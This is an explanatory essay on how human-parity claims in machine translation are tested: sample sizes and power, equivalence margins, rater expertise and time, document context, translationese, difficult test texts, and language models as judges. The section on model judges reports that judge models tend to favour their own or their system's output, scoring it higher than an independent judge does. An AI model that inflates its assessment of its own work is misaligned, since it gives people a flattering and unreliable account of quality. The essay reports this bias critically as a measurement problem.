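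Scores collected one translation at a time need a larger version of the model, with terms for strict raters and difficult texts.

### The rerun

Graham and colleagues planned to use at least 385 distinct texts in their own evaluation. They based this on the 92 texts from Microsoft's data, where the human translation scored lower than Combo-5, another version of Microsoft's system, 43.5% of the time. That figure compares translations of the same text, but the rank-sum test ignores the pairing, so differences in difficulty between texts add noise. The average scores of the human translation and Combo-5 differed by 0.137 standard deviations, which corresponds to the human translation scoring lower about 46% of the time. Detecting a difference that small takes about 825 texts, according to the power table.

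The rerun had about 900. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, 131 workers scored each document's segments in their original order and then scored the whole document. Graham and colleagues discarded half of the 13,214 ratings because the workers who gave them failed the quality checks.

| Candidate | Average for segments | Distinct segments | Average for documents | Distinct documents |
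|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation from scratch | 80.3 | 902 | 78.9 | 114 |
| Google output corrected by humans | 76.6 | 904 | 77.5 | 107 |
| Combo-6 | 76.5 | 863 | 76.0 | 106 |

The human translation's lead was statistically significant for segments but not for documents. Graham and colleagues attribute the document result to low statistical power. Their explanation is convincing because, if the true gap was as large for documents as for segments, a test with about 110 documents had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting it.

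They also call the segment-level tie between Combo-6 and the corrected Google output "legitimate" because the sample was large enough. That is a bit generous, since with about 900 texts the test would miss a difference at the 47% level around 40% of the time. The two scores differed by only 0.1 points, which is better evidence that the systems were close, because the large sample makes that estimate fairly precise.

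### Can a significant result come from too small a study?

Graham and colleagues criticise the earlier re-evaluations of Microsoft's claim for not considering statistical power. They note that with 55 documents, and a difference at the 47% level, power is only 0.08. Low power makes a test more likely to miss a real difference, so this would be a serious objection if Läubli and colleagues had found no difference between human and machine translation when raters judged documents. But they found that raters preferred the human translation, and low power doesn't make a test more likely to find a difference when there is none, as long as the analysis allows for repeated judgments.

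Low power makes significant results less trustworthy as a group, as Wei and colleagues warn. Suppose researchers run 100 comparisons, and half involve a real difference. With 80% power, they find 40 of the 50 real differences and get 2 or 3 false alarms, so about 6% of their significant results are wrong. With 8% power, they find only 4 real differences and get just as many false alarms, so nearly 40% are wrong.

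In this case, though, the rerun used different raters and many more texts, and again found the human translation ahead. The power figure of 0.08 also assumes a small difference. On fluency, raters chose the machine in only 31% of decisive judgments. Even at 33%, a slightly smaller difference, the power for 55 texts in the table is 0.89.

The more serious problem is that a significant result from a small sample can exaggerate the human translation's lead. Raters made 178 decisive judgments on the adequacy of documents. For a significant result on the sign test, at least 103 of these (58%) had to favour the human translation, and 104 did. If the true win rate had been 53%, any significant result in the human's favour would have put the lead over an even split at 8 points or more instead of 3. Läubli and colleagues suggest that their results were significant despite the modest sample because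 the effects were large. That's fair for fluency, but partly circular for adequacy, because a small sample can produce a significant result only when the observed effect is large.

### Sample sizes for equivalence

Equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is smaller than a stated margin, need a sample size of their own. Suppose the human and machine translations are truly level, so each wins 50% of decisive judgments, and researchers want an 80% chance of showing that the win rate is within a margin m of 50%. If the judgments are independent, the number of decisive judgments they need is

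n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / m²

The 1.645 comes from allowing a 5% error on each side, as in the equivalence test, and the 1.282 comes from allowing a 10% chance of failing on each side, or 20% in total. n is about 860 for a margin of 5 points and about 215 for a margin of 10 points. Without ties, 5 points of win rate equals 10 points of net preference.

Läubli and colleagues had 189 decisive judgments on the adequacy of single sentences. With that number, the 90% interval extends about 6 points on each side of the observed win rate, so even a perfect tie wouldn't have shown equivalence at a 5-point margin. That would have required at least about 270 decisive judgments.

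Researchers should probably plan for more than 860 decisive judgments, because two translators are rarely exactly equal. If the human's true win rate is 52%, a study needs about 1,700 such judgments for the same chance of showing equivalence within 5 points.

Ties can raise or lower the number of judgments a study needs, depending on the measure. If a fifth of judgments are ties, a study that needs 860 decisive judgments must collect about 1,075 in total. Showing that the net preference is within 10 points takes only about 685, because the ties then count as evidence that the translations are close.

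Judging each document more than once further raises the number of judgments needed, because judgments of the same document are correlated. With four judgments per document and the correlation found for adequacy in 2018, a study with a 5-point margin would need about 1,500 judgments covering some 370 documents, allowing for ties. At the rates Läubli and colleagues paid, and assuming that pay follows the amount of text, the judging would cost about $4,000, which isn't much for a claim of this importance. Finding enough texts is the bigger obstacle, since the WMT 2017 test set contained only 123 articles originally written in Chinese. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of raters judging those articles would provide no more information than about 680 independent judgments.

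### Stretching the budget

The easiest way to improve a study is to compare translations of the same texts. Freitag and colleagues simulated new MQM studies from their existing ratings and found that comparisons between systems were more accurate when raters judged the same documents and the same sentences for each system. Using the same rater for both versions of a sentence helped further. Their simulations used only three consecutive sentences from each document, which lets raters cover more documents but shows them less of each one.

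Researchers can also stop collecting judgments early when the answer is already clear. Wei and colleagues use interim testing, a method from medical trials in which researchers fix the number of checks in advance and set a stricter p-value threshold than 0.05. Checking every day and stopping once the p-value drops below 0.05 would produce too many false positives. In their data, interim testing saved 18% of judgments at the same power, and the saving rose to 27% when they tripled the budget.

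A comparison between two nearly equal translations will rarely stop early, because neither is clearly better. But WMT compares many systems at once, so it could move judgments from systems that are plainly worse than the human translation to those close enough for parity to be in question.

Automatic metrics, the programs that score translations without human help, can reduce the number of human judgments. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation*, adapt a method called prediction-powered inference. People judge a small set of texts, and a metric scores those and a much larger set. The estimated difference between two candidates is

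λ × (average metric difference on the unjudged texts) + average of (human difference − λ × metric difference) on the judged texts

The weight λ sets how much the metric counts. If the metric favours the machine by 5 points on every text, that bias is added in the first term and subtracted in the second, so it cancels. Even a badly biased metric can therefore make the estimate more precise, provided that its differences correlate with the human ones. When there are many unjudged texts, the share of human judgments saved is roughly the square of that correlation. A correlation of 0.5 saves about 25%, which would cut 860 judgments to about 645, while a correlation of 0.3 saves only 9%.

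Metrics can reduce the number of human judgments a study needs only so far, because no metric can predict the quirks of an individual rater. For the crowd scores from WMT 2021, Wei and colleagues estimate that even a perfect metric would make each human judgment only as informative as 1.3 judgments without the metric. They conclude that most comparisons need two or three times as much data.

Another drawback is that the method costs more in studies of human parity. Gao and colleagues compare two machine systems, so each extra unjudged text costs almost nothing. Comparing a machine with human translators requires a human translation of every extra text, which will often cost more than having someone judge it. The method is therefore most useful where human translations already exist, as in a company's archive.

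## Who judges, and how much of the text they see

A larger sample makes a result more precise, but it doesn't help if the raters overlook the errors that separate the two translations. What raters notice depends on their training, how much time they have, how much of the text they see, and what questions they have to answer.

### Professional translators and other bilinguals

In 2018, Toral and colleagues tested whether expertise matters by having five people rank the same translations. Two were professional translators, and three were language-technology researchers who were native speakers of Chinese with advanced English. The raters worked through 49 news documents in order. For each sentence, they ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations with the neighbouring source sentences in view. This produced 6,675 pairwise judgments, but the comparison between the two groups uses only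 the 3,873 on text originally written in Chinese.

| | Professional translators | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation (TrueSkill score) | 2.25 | 1.32 |
| Microsoft's system | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Google's system | −3.46 | −2.27 |
| Human lead over Microsoft | 1.05 | 0.38 |
| Agreement within the group (kappa) | 0.254 | 0.130 |

The human translation's lead over Microsoft's was statistically significant among the professionals but not among the researchers. Part of this difference is probably noise, because less consistent judgments push all the scores closer together. But the human translation's lead over Microsoft's was nearly two-thirds smaller among the researchers, while Microsoft's lead over Google was only about a third smaller. The researchers could tell a good translation from a mediocre one but had more trouble telling two good ones apart, which is what a test of parity requires.

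The professionals' kappa comes from a single pair of people, and thousands of judgments can't make up for having so few. The three researchers form three pairs, with kappas of 0.057, 0.135 and 0.195, so one pair came fairly close to the professionals. Even if all five people had been equally skilled, the professionals would have had the highest of the four kappas about a quarter of the time. The groups also differed in native language as well as training, since one professional was a native speaker of English and none of the researchers was. The study shows that these two translators saw a difference that these three researchers mostly missed, but other studies are needed to show that this is typical.

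Freitag and colleagues provided much more evidence in 2021. The systems they tested date from 2020, so the rankings are out of date, but the raters' behaviour is still informative. Freitag and colleagues had three professional translators mark the errors in every segment using MQM, then compared the results with WMT's original scores.

For English to German, WMT's raters, a mix of researchers and translators, placed the three human translations first, fourth and last of ten candidates. The MQM raters placed all three at the top, with 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41 error points per segment against 2.02 for the best machine. The translation that WMT's raters placed last was a paraphrase, in which linguists had reworded an existing translation as much as they could. Freitag and colleagues suggest that less expert raters prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. MQM makes it harder for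 that preference to affect the scores, since a rater has to point to an error before penalizing a translation.

For Chinese to English, WMT's crowd workers ranked a human translation last of nine, while professionals using MQM ranked it above every machine translation. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, because the crowd workers compared each translation with a reference instead of the Chinese source. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Freitag and colleagues gave both groups the same scale. The professionals again ranked the human translations higher than the crowd workers did.

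### Six minutes a segment

Professional raters can also be rushed. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, 13 professional translators rated English-to-Russian translations from WMT 2024 without time pressure. They used a new method, RATE, in which raters mark the severity of errors on a five-point scale and then score accuracy and fluency separately from 1 to 100. A second group of in-house evaluators, who were fluent in English but weren't required to have a translation background, rated the same texts with WMT's method, ESA.

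| Raters | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's raters, using ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house evaluators, using ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators, using RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The professionals found about seven times as many errors as WMT's raters. The new method can't explain most of this difference, because the in-house group used WMT's method and still found five times as many. But the experiment can't separate the effect of skill from that of time spent, since the most qualified group also took the longest.

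More marks don't always mean more real errors. The professionals marked 90% of the errors that WMT's raters had found, which suggests that the hurried raters mostly caught real problems but missed many others. But the professionals marked only 65% of the errors that the in-house group had found, so two careful groups can disagree on roughly a third of the errors that one of them marks.

Hurried ratings make parity easier to find. On these texts, WMT's scores put the human translation in the same ranking cluster as six of the seven machines. The professionals' scores divided the same eight candidates into seven clusters. The small sample explains part of the difference, because WMT's raters did separate the human translation from the machines on the full test set.

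The professionals' results also show how much the verdict depends on the way a study combines its scores. These are the three leading candidates:

| | Human | Dubformer | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Fluency | 87.1 | 84.1 | 78.8 |
| Average of the two | 83.94 | 83.87 | 80.60 |
| Weighted errors, MQM formula (lower is better) | 9.38 | 8.21 | 9.27 |

The human translation came first on the average because its lead in fluency slightly outweighed its deficit in accuracy. Its 0.07-point margin over Dubformer is too small to matter. It came third on weighted errors because the MQM formula gives 5 points to a major error (severity 4 or 5) and only 1 point to a minor one (severity 2 or 3). Errors of meaning had an average severity of 3.9, so many counted as major. Errors of grammar, style and the like averaged 2.7 and mostly counted as minor.

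Suppose one translation has a single mistranslation of severity 4, and another has four clumsy phrases of severity 3. The MQM formula gives the first 5 penalty points and the second 4, so the clumsy translation wins. Adding up the severities gives 4 and 12, so the clumsy translation loses. Neither formula is wrong, since a court would probably prefer the clumsy translation and a magazine the other one.

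The paper concludes that the best machines may have overtaken human translators in accuracy while still lagging behind in fluency. That is a fair reading of the results on this test set. But the study compares the machines with only one human reference translation, in one language pair, so the accuracy result could mean only that the reference was a bit careless. Most of the paper's authors work at Yandex, whose own system was among the eight tested. That system ranked third for fluency and sixth for accuracy, so Yandex stands to gain from a method that gives fluency more weight.

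### Why whole documents favoured the human

In the 2018 study by Läubli and colleagues, professional translators found no significant difference in adequacy between human and machine translations of single sentences, but preferred the human translations of whole documents. In articles where this happened, the researchers found errors that a reader can see only by comparing sentences. In one six-sentence article about a phone app, the human translator used the name "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while Microsoft's system translated it as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move".

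In their longer paper of 2020, Läubli and colleagues describe an article about a festival in Hong Kong. The machine called it the "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next. Someone who reads only the second sentence, in English, has little reason to suspect an error. In another article, about the female Olympic shooter Zhang Binbin, the machine wrote "his family" and later "their parents". A rater who saw either phrase alone might not know it was wrong.

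Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it had no way to keep names and pronouns consistent, while the human translator could read the whole article. Judges who see only isolated sentences cannot credit the human for this consistency, and they miss many of the machine's mistakes.

The WMT results for 2019 show the same pattern, with many more raters. Läubli and colleagues report that a human translation led one English-to-Czech system by 0.11 to 0.22 standard deviations when raters scored segments alone, by 0.24 when they scored segments with the document in view, and by 0.39 when they scored whole documents. A year earlier, under WMT's old procedure, the same system had beaten the human translation.

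### Now that machines read the whole document

The best current systems can process an entire article at once, so they should be less likely to give an app three different names. The English-to-Korean ESA experiment by Kim and colleagues, which used documents assembled from different systems' segments, shows the difference context makes with newer systems.

| Average score | Segments alone | Whole documents | Patchworks |
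|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 89.2 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.6 | 92.0 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.5 | 89.2 | 88.9 |
| Claude 4 | 87.0 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| Average of all nine machines | 85.2 | 85.5 | 86.4 |
| Human lead over that average | 4.0 | 6.3 | 5.4 |

Gemini scored about as well as the human translation whether or not raters saw the document, so context didn't reveal a gap between the best machine and the human the way it had in 2018. Against most of the other systems, the human translation did better when raters saw the document. For example, its lead over Claude 4 grew from 2.2 points to 5.5.

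The human's lead over the average machine may have grown mainly because the surrounding text helps raters understand why a freer human translation is right. This is only a guess, because the experiment covered 23 documents and Kim and colleagues didn't test for this effect. Consistency probably isn't the main reason, because the lead also grew in the patchworks, where neighbouring segments could come from any system and nobody's terminology stayed consistent.

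Raters may see a whole document but be asked to score only its segments. ESA collects a score for each segment and averages them to get the document score, so a rater who notices that a character's level of politeness keeps changing has no obvious place to record it. Kim and colleagues found that raters didn't mark more errors at the joins between segments in a patchwork, even though other raters could tell patchworks from real documents. In 2018, Läubli and colleagues instead asked for one judgment per document, so a translation's use of three different names for the same app could decide the result. A parity result based on segment scores is therefore weak evidence that the machine's documents are coherent, even if raters had every document on screen.

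Recent evidence on whether machine translations of long texts are coherent is mixed. In *DiscoX*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested language models on long expert texts and found that they still fell short of expert translators in overall coherence, specialist terminology and professional style. The paper introduces an automatic scoring system for this purpose, so the comparison presumably relies partly on a machine judge.

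Ferstler and colleagues found no sign that showing readers more text favors the human translation. Their readers preferred it in 63% of comparisons after reading about 30 pages of a novel, and in 68% when comparing passages of about 300 words. The translation agents worked from a shared terminology guide and checked the full draft for consistency, so errors like the Python festival one were probably rare. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because readers judged the short passages second, when they already knew the story, and made only 30 judgments of long excerpts. The two readers of each book preferred the same version of the long excerpt for only 6 of the 15 books.

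Researchers can therefore no longer assume that switching from sentences to documents will reveal a human advantage, at least over the strongest systems. This weakens the original argument for showing raters documents. Documents are still the better choice, because a rater who sees only one sentence can't check a pronoun or a name, whether a person or a machine translated it.

### Judging without the source

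Läubli and colleagues also found that raters' preferences depended on what they were asked to judge. Raters who saw only the English and judged fluency preferred the human translation even in single sentences. Raters who judged the adequacy of single sentences had no significant preference.

Part of the reason may be that the adequacy raters, mostly native speakers of Chinese, were more forgiving of literal English. But in RATE, the same 13 translators scored both qualities, and they also placed the human translation higher on fluency than on accuracy, so a difference between groups of raters can't be the full explanation.

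Hiding the source may also conceal some faults in human translations. In the Chinese-to-English data of Freitag and colleagues, human translations lost more points than machine translations for omissions (0.65 against 0.51 per segment) and additions (0.11 against 0.03). A reader without the source can't see either fault. But such a reader also misses many mistranslations, for which machine translations lost nearly twice as many points as human ones, so hiding the source can help either side.

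The simplest explanation is that human translators sometimes give up a little accuracy to make a text read well. The second professional translation that Läubli and colleagues ordered is a clear example, because the agency had edited it heavily for natural English. Raters who compared whole documents preferred it to Microsoft's machine translation by 61% to 18% on fluency, but by only 50% to 41% on adequacy, which was not a significant difference. In a sentence about how executives of the retailer Suning had recently been meeting Apple often, the edited translation drops "recently". The English still reads well, so a reader would need the source to notice the omission.

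An obvious objection is that judging a text without its source isn't judging a translation at all. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, make this argument about automatic metrics that compare a translation with a human reference. They argue that adequacy is a relation between a translation and its source, so the target text alone can't establish it. A reference can't replace the source either. In the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", the proposal could be either man's. If the reference makes it Mohan's, a translation that keeps the ambiguity will look wrong although it is more faithful.

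The argument is sound for adequacy. But Gain and colleagues accept that raters can largely judge fluency from the translation alone, so studies can still ask them about it, as long as they don't present the answer as a verdict on the whole translation. The readers Ferstler and colleagues recruited, for example, never saw the French, Polish or Japanese originals. Their preferences are good evidence about which version is more enjoyable to read, which is most of what a publisher's customers care about, but no evidence about which is more faithful to the author.

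Fluency is also worth asking about separately, because a rater who can see the source may understand a stiff sentence only with the original's help, which the eventual reader won't have. The safest design is to ask about both meaning and fluency and report the answers separately, since combining them requires deciding how to weigh natural wording against mistranslations. Microsoft's raters in 2018 judged only meaning, so that study didn't measure fluency, where the human translation's lead was clearest.

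### Language models as judges

Careful professional raters are expensive. The 13 Russian translators marked 3,976 translations at six minutes each, which is roughly 400 hours of work. A language model could mark the same translations overnight, so researchers increasingly ask whether it can replace human raters.

Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, added human raters to the rankings that WMT uses for automatic metrics. They treated one set of MQM ratings as the truth and measured how well other human raters and metrics reproduced its ranking of translation systems. In the 2020 data for English to German, the best human raters scored 96.5% and the best metric 86.8%. In the 2023 data, the best human raters scored 93.5%, while GEMBA-MQM, which has the language model GPT-4 mark errors, scored 94.5%.

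Proietti and colleagues don't conclude that metrics have reached parity with human raters. Sharing a ranking cluster with a human doesn't establish equivalence for either metrics or translations, and the 2023 comparison used only 145 segments. Some of the human ratings may have been poor. The test sets may also be too easy, since a metric that measures only fluency did as well as one group of human raters. A metric can also score highly by matching the rating habits of the particular people whose ratings it is scored against.

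A judge that ranks machine translations well may still misjudge human ones, which is a further problem for parity studies. Freitag and colleagues tested the metrics of 2020 for this. For English to German, the average correlation between the metrics' rankings and the MQM ranking was 0.64 when all the translations were by machines, but fell to 0.12 when human translations were added. Those metrics are now old, but few tests of newer judges report this comparison.

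Where researchers have compared automatic scores with readers' preferences, the results are discouraging. Ferstler and colleagues scored the translated novels in their study with two trained metrics and a set of questions put to the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The machine translations scored higher on all three, although readers had preferred the human ones by about two to one. The translation agents had used a modified version of the same questions to review and revise their drafts, so the machine translations' high scores on those questions aren't surprising.

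*MITRA-Swarm* (2026) describes a similar effect in a system for translating classical texts. In all 12 conditions, a judge model inside the system scored the system's output 1.9 to 6.8 points higher than a separate judge did. The paper calls this self-preference, but some of the gap could arise because the internal judge is more lenient in general, or because the system selected translations that this judge liked. Whatever the cause, a parity study shouldn't use a judge that helped produce the translations.

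Automatic judges, like less expert raters, may also favour literal translations. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) cites findings that automatic metrics give higher scores to literal translations of idioms and that language models tend to favour their own output. These tendencies could explain why the judge model in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* ranked corrected machine output far above human translations written from scratch. The FACET paper notes that the corrected versions may simply be more polished, and that only human judgments can settle the question.

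Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) made the most detailed comparison of models with human raters, in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*. They replaced one human rater at a time with a model and checked whether agreement within the group fell. On MQM scores from 2023, agreement usually fell. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash on Chinese to English, which agreed with the humans about as well as they agreed with each other. Agreement was low for everyone, and Almaghout and colleagues consider both humans and models unreliable in most settings.

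The models did worst on minor errors. On a scale where 1 means that two raters marked matching errors throughout, agreement on minor errors was 0.33 between two humans and 0.12 to 0.17 between a model and a human. For major errors, it was 0.45 between two humans and 0.31 to 0.43 between a model and a human. Almaghout and colleagues note that minor errors increasingly separate the best systems, so the models are weakest on the errors that matter most in a parity study. These weren't the strongest models of 2026, and two of the four ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so better judges may agree with humans more closely.

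There is some evidence that language models agree with human judges. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) found that scores from Gemini 3 Flash correlated with those of native speakers at above 0.86 for French and Indonesian, and at 0.73 or more for Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian. The paper compares this with a typical correlation of 0.48 between two human raters using ESA. However, that figure comes from a different study with different texts, and correlations rise when the translations vary more in quality. A judge can agree with people about which translations are good and which are terrible, and still be no help in choosing between two excellent ones.

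Automatic metrics can also underrate serious errors. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports that metrics usually matched human judgment but gave overly high scores to sentences in which only the key word was wrong. They also missed problems with register and with coherence within a paragraph. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem with coherence. All 14 metrics they tried, including two that use language models, ranked the systems in the same order for patchworks and for real documents.

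For now, a claim of parity shouldn't rest on a language model's judgments alone. Noisy judgments make a finding of "no significant difference" more likely, and a bias toward literal or machine-written text can rank the machine translation above the human one. But the human raters used instead are often hurried. In the Russian data, GEMBA-MQM marked 44% of the errors that the professional translators had found, while WMT's raters marked 21%. A model could therefore suggest possible errors for professional raters to accept or reject.

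## Which source texts and which human translations are used

Even careful raters can find a difference between two translators only if the source texts allow their translations to differ. The result also depends on who made the human translation and how much time and help they had.

### Text that started out in English

Half of the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's 2018 study had been translated from English, so half of the Chinese-to-English test consisted of translating English articles back into English. The sentences came from WMT, whose organisers saved money by using one test set for both directions. They took 1,001 sentences from Chinese newspapers and 1,000 from English ones, and had people translate each half into the other language.

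Translated text differs from text first written in the same language, and researchers call the differences translationese. Translators tend to simplify, to spell out what the original left unsaid, and to prefer conventional wording. For example, if an English article says that a minister "threw a colleague under the bus", a translator might write the Chinese for "blamed a colleague to protect himself". A machine can then translate the Chinese word for word, because the translator has already worked out what the idiom means.

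Toral and colleagues found signs of this simplification in the test set. In samples of about 22,270 words each, the proportion of distinct words was 13% higher in original Chinese than in Chinese translated from English. They also split their five raters' rankings by original language. On 299 sentences first written in Chinese, the human translation ranked significantly higher than Microsoft's system, with TrueSkill scores of 1.94 and 1.20. On 204 sentences first written in English, the machine scored 1.06 and the human 0.77, which was not a significant difference. Those 204 sentences came from only eight articles, so this result doesn't show that the two were equal.

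Graham and colleagues split Microsoft's own scores in the same way, which shows who benefited from the easier text:

| Candidate | First written in Chinese | First written in English | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation from scratch | 67.1 | 70.0 | 2.9 |
| Google output corrected by humans | 64.1 | 70.3 | 6.2 |
| Combo-6 | 64.3 | 73.8 | 9.5 |
| Sogou | 56.2 | 68.8 | 12.6 |
| Microsoft's public system | 50.9 | 61.1 | 10.2 |
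| Google's public system | 48.5 | 60.0 | 11.5 |
| WMT's original reference | 61.1 | 63.0 | 1.9 |

The four machines scored about 10 to 13 points higher on text originally written in English than on the other half of the test, while the from-scratch human translation scored only 3 points higher. This difference moved Combo-6 from 2.8 points behind the human translation on the other half to 3.8 ahead on the English half, so the two halves together looked like a tie. Each half contains only about 90 texts, so these figures are rough.

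In the last row, WMT's "reference" for the half that started out in English was the original English article. Raters scored it as if it were a translation from Chinese and put it almost 11 points below Combo-6, probably because they were checking it against the Chinese, and the Chinese translator had departed from the original in places. A machine translation that followed the Chinese closely could therefore score higher than the original article.

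Graham and colleagues found the same pattern in WMT's human evaluations for 2017 and 2018, which covered eight languages paired with English in both directions. In 296 of 302 results for individual systems, the score was higher on text originally written in the target language than on text originally written in the source language. The average gain ranged from 1.7 points (Russian to English) to 18 points (English to Latvian).

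Articles first written in German scored lower than those first written in English when systems translated into English, but higher when systems translated into German. Differences in subject matter can't explain this reversal, because if German newspaper articles were easier to translate than English ones, they would score higher in both directions.

Nearly all the machines benefited, so their ranking usually changed little. The problem is more serious for a parity study, where one side gains much more than the other. WMT has used only original source texts since 2019, as Läubli and colleagues recommend.

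### Why easy texts produce ties

An original text can still be too easy to translate. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) gives the single word "Washington" as an example of the easiest English texts in WMT's 2024 test. Any two competent translators will get this right, so raters can only call a tie or choose at random.

A study that uses mostly easy texts can miss a difference that appears only on hard ones. Suppose a fifth of the texts are hard, and raters prefer the human translation in 60% of judgments on those texts and the machine translation in 30%. On the easy texts, they prefer each in 25% of judgments and rate the rest as ties. The net preference for the human translation is then 30 percentage points on hard texts but only 6 overall. With 200 independent judgments, the study would detect the overall preference about 20% of the time, but it would almost always detect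 a preference if all 200 judgments were on hard texts.

A larger sample with the same mix of easy and hard texts would not solve this. With an equivalence margin of 10 points, a large enough study could correctly conclude that the translations are equivalent on average even if the machine was much worse on the hard texts.

A 100-point scale can also leave little room for a human translator to outscore a machine. On WMT's 2024 test, the best system for each language almost always scored between 90 and 100. A tie on such texts is still valid evidence about texts of that kind, which may be all that a business translating only delivery notices needs.

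### Harder texts at WMT

In 2025, Kocmi and colleagues tried to make WMT's test harder. They used Sentinel, a program trained on human scores from earlier years, to predict from each source text alone how high its translations would score. They applied it to news, social media threads and speech, kept the documents with the lowest predicted scores, and removed garbled ones by hand. For English news, they collected only opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than reports of events.

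Before the human evaluation, they also kept only the half of the material that systems had translated most differently. This removes many comparisons between near-identical sentences, which would probably end in ties and tell raters little. On the final test, even the best system often scored below 90.

However, difficulty is hard to predict. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of texts by difficulty, an earlier version of Sentinel reached 0.18 on the 2024 data, and text length alone reached 0.12. Even ranking texts by their actual average score across all systems and languages would have reached only about 0.22. This is partly because a text can be hard for one system or language and easy for another, and presumably also because human scores are noisy.

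Some texts that the program classed as difficult look simple, such as "City get a nice easy draw at home". Here "draw" probably means the choice of opponents in a cup competition, and a translator who takes it to mean a tied match will mistranslate the sentence.

The fiction in the 2025 test didn't go through this selection because there was too little to choose from. All the English fiction came from the first two chapters of one amateur story, which supplied 85 segments. The best systems usually did better on this story than on the other kinds of text, but a good score on one author's prose is weak evidence about fiction in general.

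When the source is speech, human translators and machine translation systems may start from different texts. For videos in Czech, people corrected the automatic transcripts before the human translators began, while the competing systems received the original videos and the uncorrected transcripts. If the human translation ranks higher, some of its lead may come from the better transcript.

### Texts chosen because machines fail

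Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built the Last Translation Benchmark from texts that leading machine translation systems get wrong. A contributor writes or finds a source text, translates it, and looks at up to ten machine translations. The contributor then writes rules for what a translation must get right. The text enters the benchmark only if at least eight of ten machine translations break a rule and the contributor's own translation breaks none. A second contributor checks that an expert translator could be expected to pass too. By September 2026 the benchmark had 3,456 examples.

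Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech using the usual word for a nurse. That word is feminine, but the nurses must be men because they hold a men's record.

On 911 of the texts, the best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied every rule about 40% of the time. The human translations did so 90% to nearly 100% of the time, depending on which language model did the checking. The benchmark would have rejected any text on which the human failed, so this gap doesn't measure how much better people translate. Zouhar and colleagues make the same point and add that the benchmark isn't meant to estimate the quality a typical user gets.

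The human side's second advantage is that the contributor knows what the trap is. When the researchers gave language models the rules before they translated, the models' average success rate rose from 7% to 90%. Professional translators who see only the source text would give a fairer human score.

The researchers also asked 22 people to rate translations of 317 of the examples, first without the rules and then with them:

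| Average rating | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor's translation | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Google Translate | 39.4 | 27.7 |

Without the rules, the raters scored Gemini only 4.4 points below the human, even though the texts were chosen because machines get them wrong. The raters may have missed the errors or thought them less important than the contributor did. Raters in an ordinary parity study also have no rules, so they could miss or discount the same errors.

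### What a fair sample would be

Choosing texts on which machines fail can make a machine look much worse than an equally good human translator. Suppose a person and a machine translate the same 1,000 sentences and each gets 100 wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. On the 100 sentences that the machine got wrong, the machine scores zero and the person gets about 90 right. On the 100 that the person got wrong, the scores are reversed.

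WMT's method is much less vulnerable to this problem because Sentinel predicts difficulty before anyone sees the new translations. A system therefore doesn't lose points merely because it did badly by chance on a particular sentence. But Sentinel was trained mainly on scores for machine translations, and the texts that are hard for machines aren't quite the same as those that are hard for people. In the 2024 data, the rank correlation between the human translator's scores and those of each of four machines was 0.11 to 0.14, compared with 0.15 to 0.22 between pairs of machines.

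These correlations are all low, but the human translation differed from the machine systems in every comparison. WMT's selection therefore probably favours the human translation slightly, compared with a random sample of the same material. Kocmi and colleagues point out that good human translations are also harder to obtain for hard texts, which has the opposite effect. The selection didn't guarantee a human win, since human translations reached the top cluster for only six of 15 language pairs.

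Source texts should be a representative sample of the kind of text the parity claim covers. To test whether a machine can translate a hospital's letters, researchers should draw letters at random from the hospital's files. To test a claim of parity on news, they should sample routine reports as well as opinion pieces from many newspapers, all first written in the source language.

Researchers can still include extra hard texts, as long as they report the two groups separately and weight them by how common they really are:

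overall preference = (share of hard texts × preference on hard texts) + (share of easy texts × preference on easy texts)

In the earlier example, a fifth of texts were hard, with a net preference of 30 points for the human translation on those and no net preference on the rest. If hard texts made up half of the sample, the unweighted average would be 15 points. Weighting by their actual share gives 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 0, or 6 points. A study should report both the 6 and the 30, because the 30 is more relevant to someone with mostly hard texts to translate.

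To avoid favouring humans or machines, researchers could ask translators who aren't otherwise involved in the study to grade the difficulty of each source text. They could also combine types of text that machines have mistranslated in the past with types that people have mistranslated.

### Two professionals, one set of articles

The choice of human translation can matter even more than the choice of texts. Läubli and colleagues had raters compare the second professional translation, which they had ordered from another agency, with both Microsoft's human translation and Combo-6. These are the results for adequacy, with ties making up the rest:

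| Comparison | Single sentences | Whole documents |
|---|---|---|
| First human against second human | 56.7% to 32.7% | 64% to 27% |
| First human against machine | 41.4% to 49.5% | 52% to 37% |
| Second human against machine | 46.6% to 34.6% | 50% to 41% |

On whole documents, raters preferred one professional's translation to the other's by a net 37 points. They preferred the two human translations to the machine's by smaller margins, 15 and 9 points.

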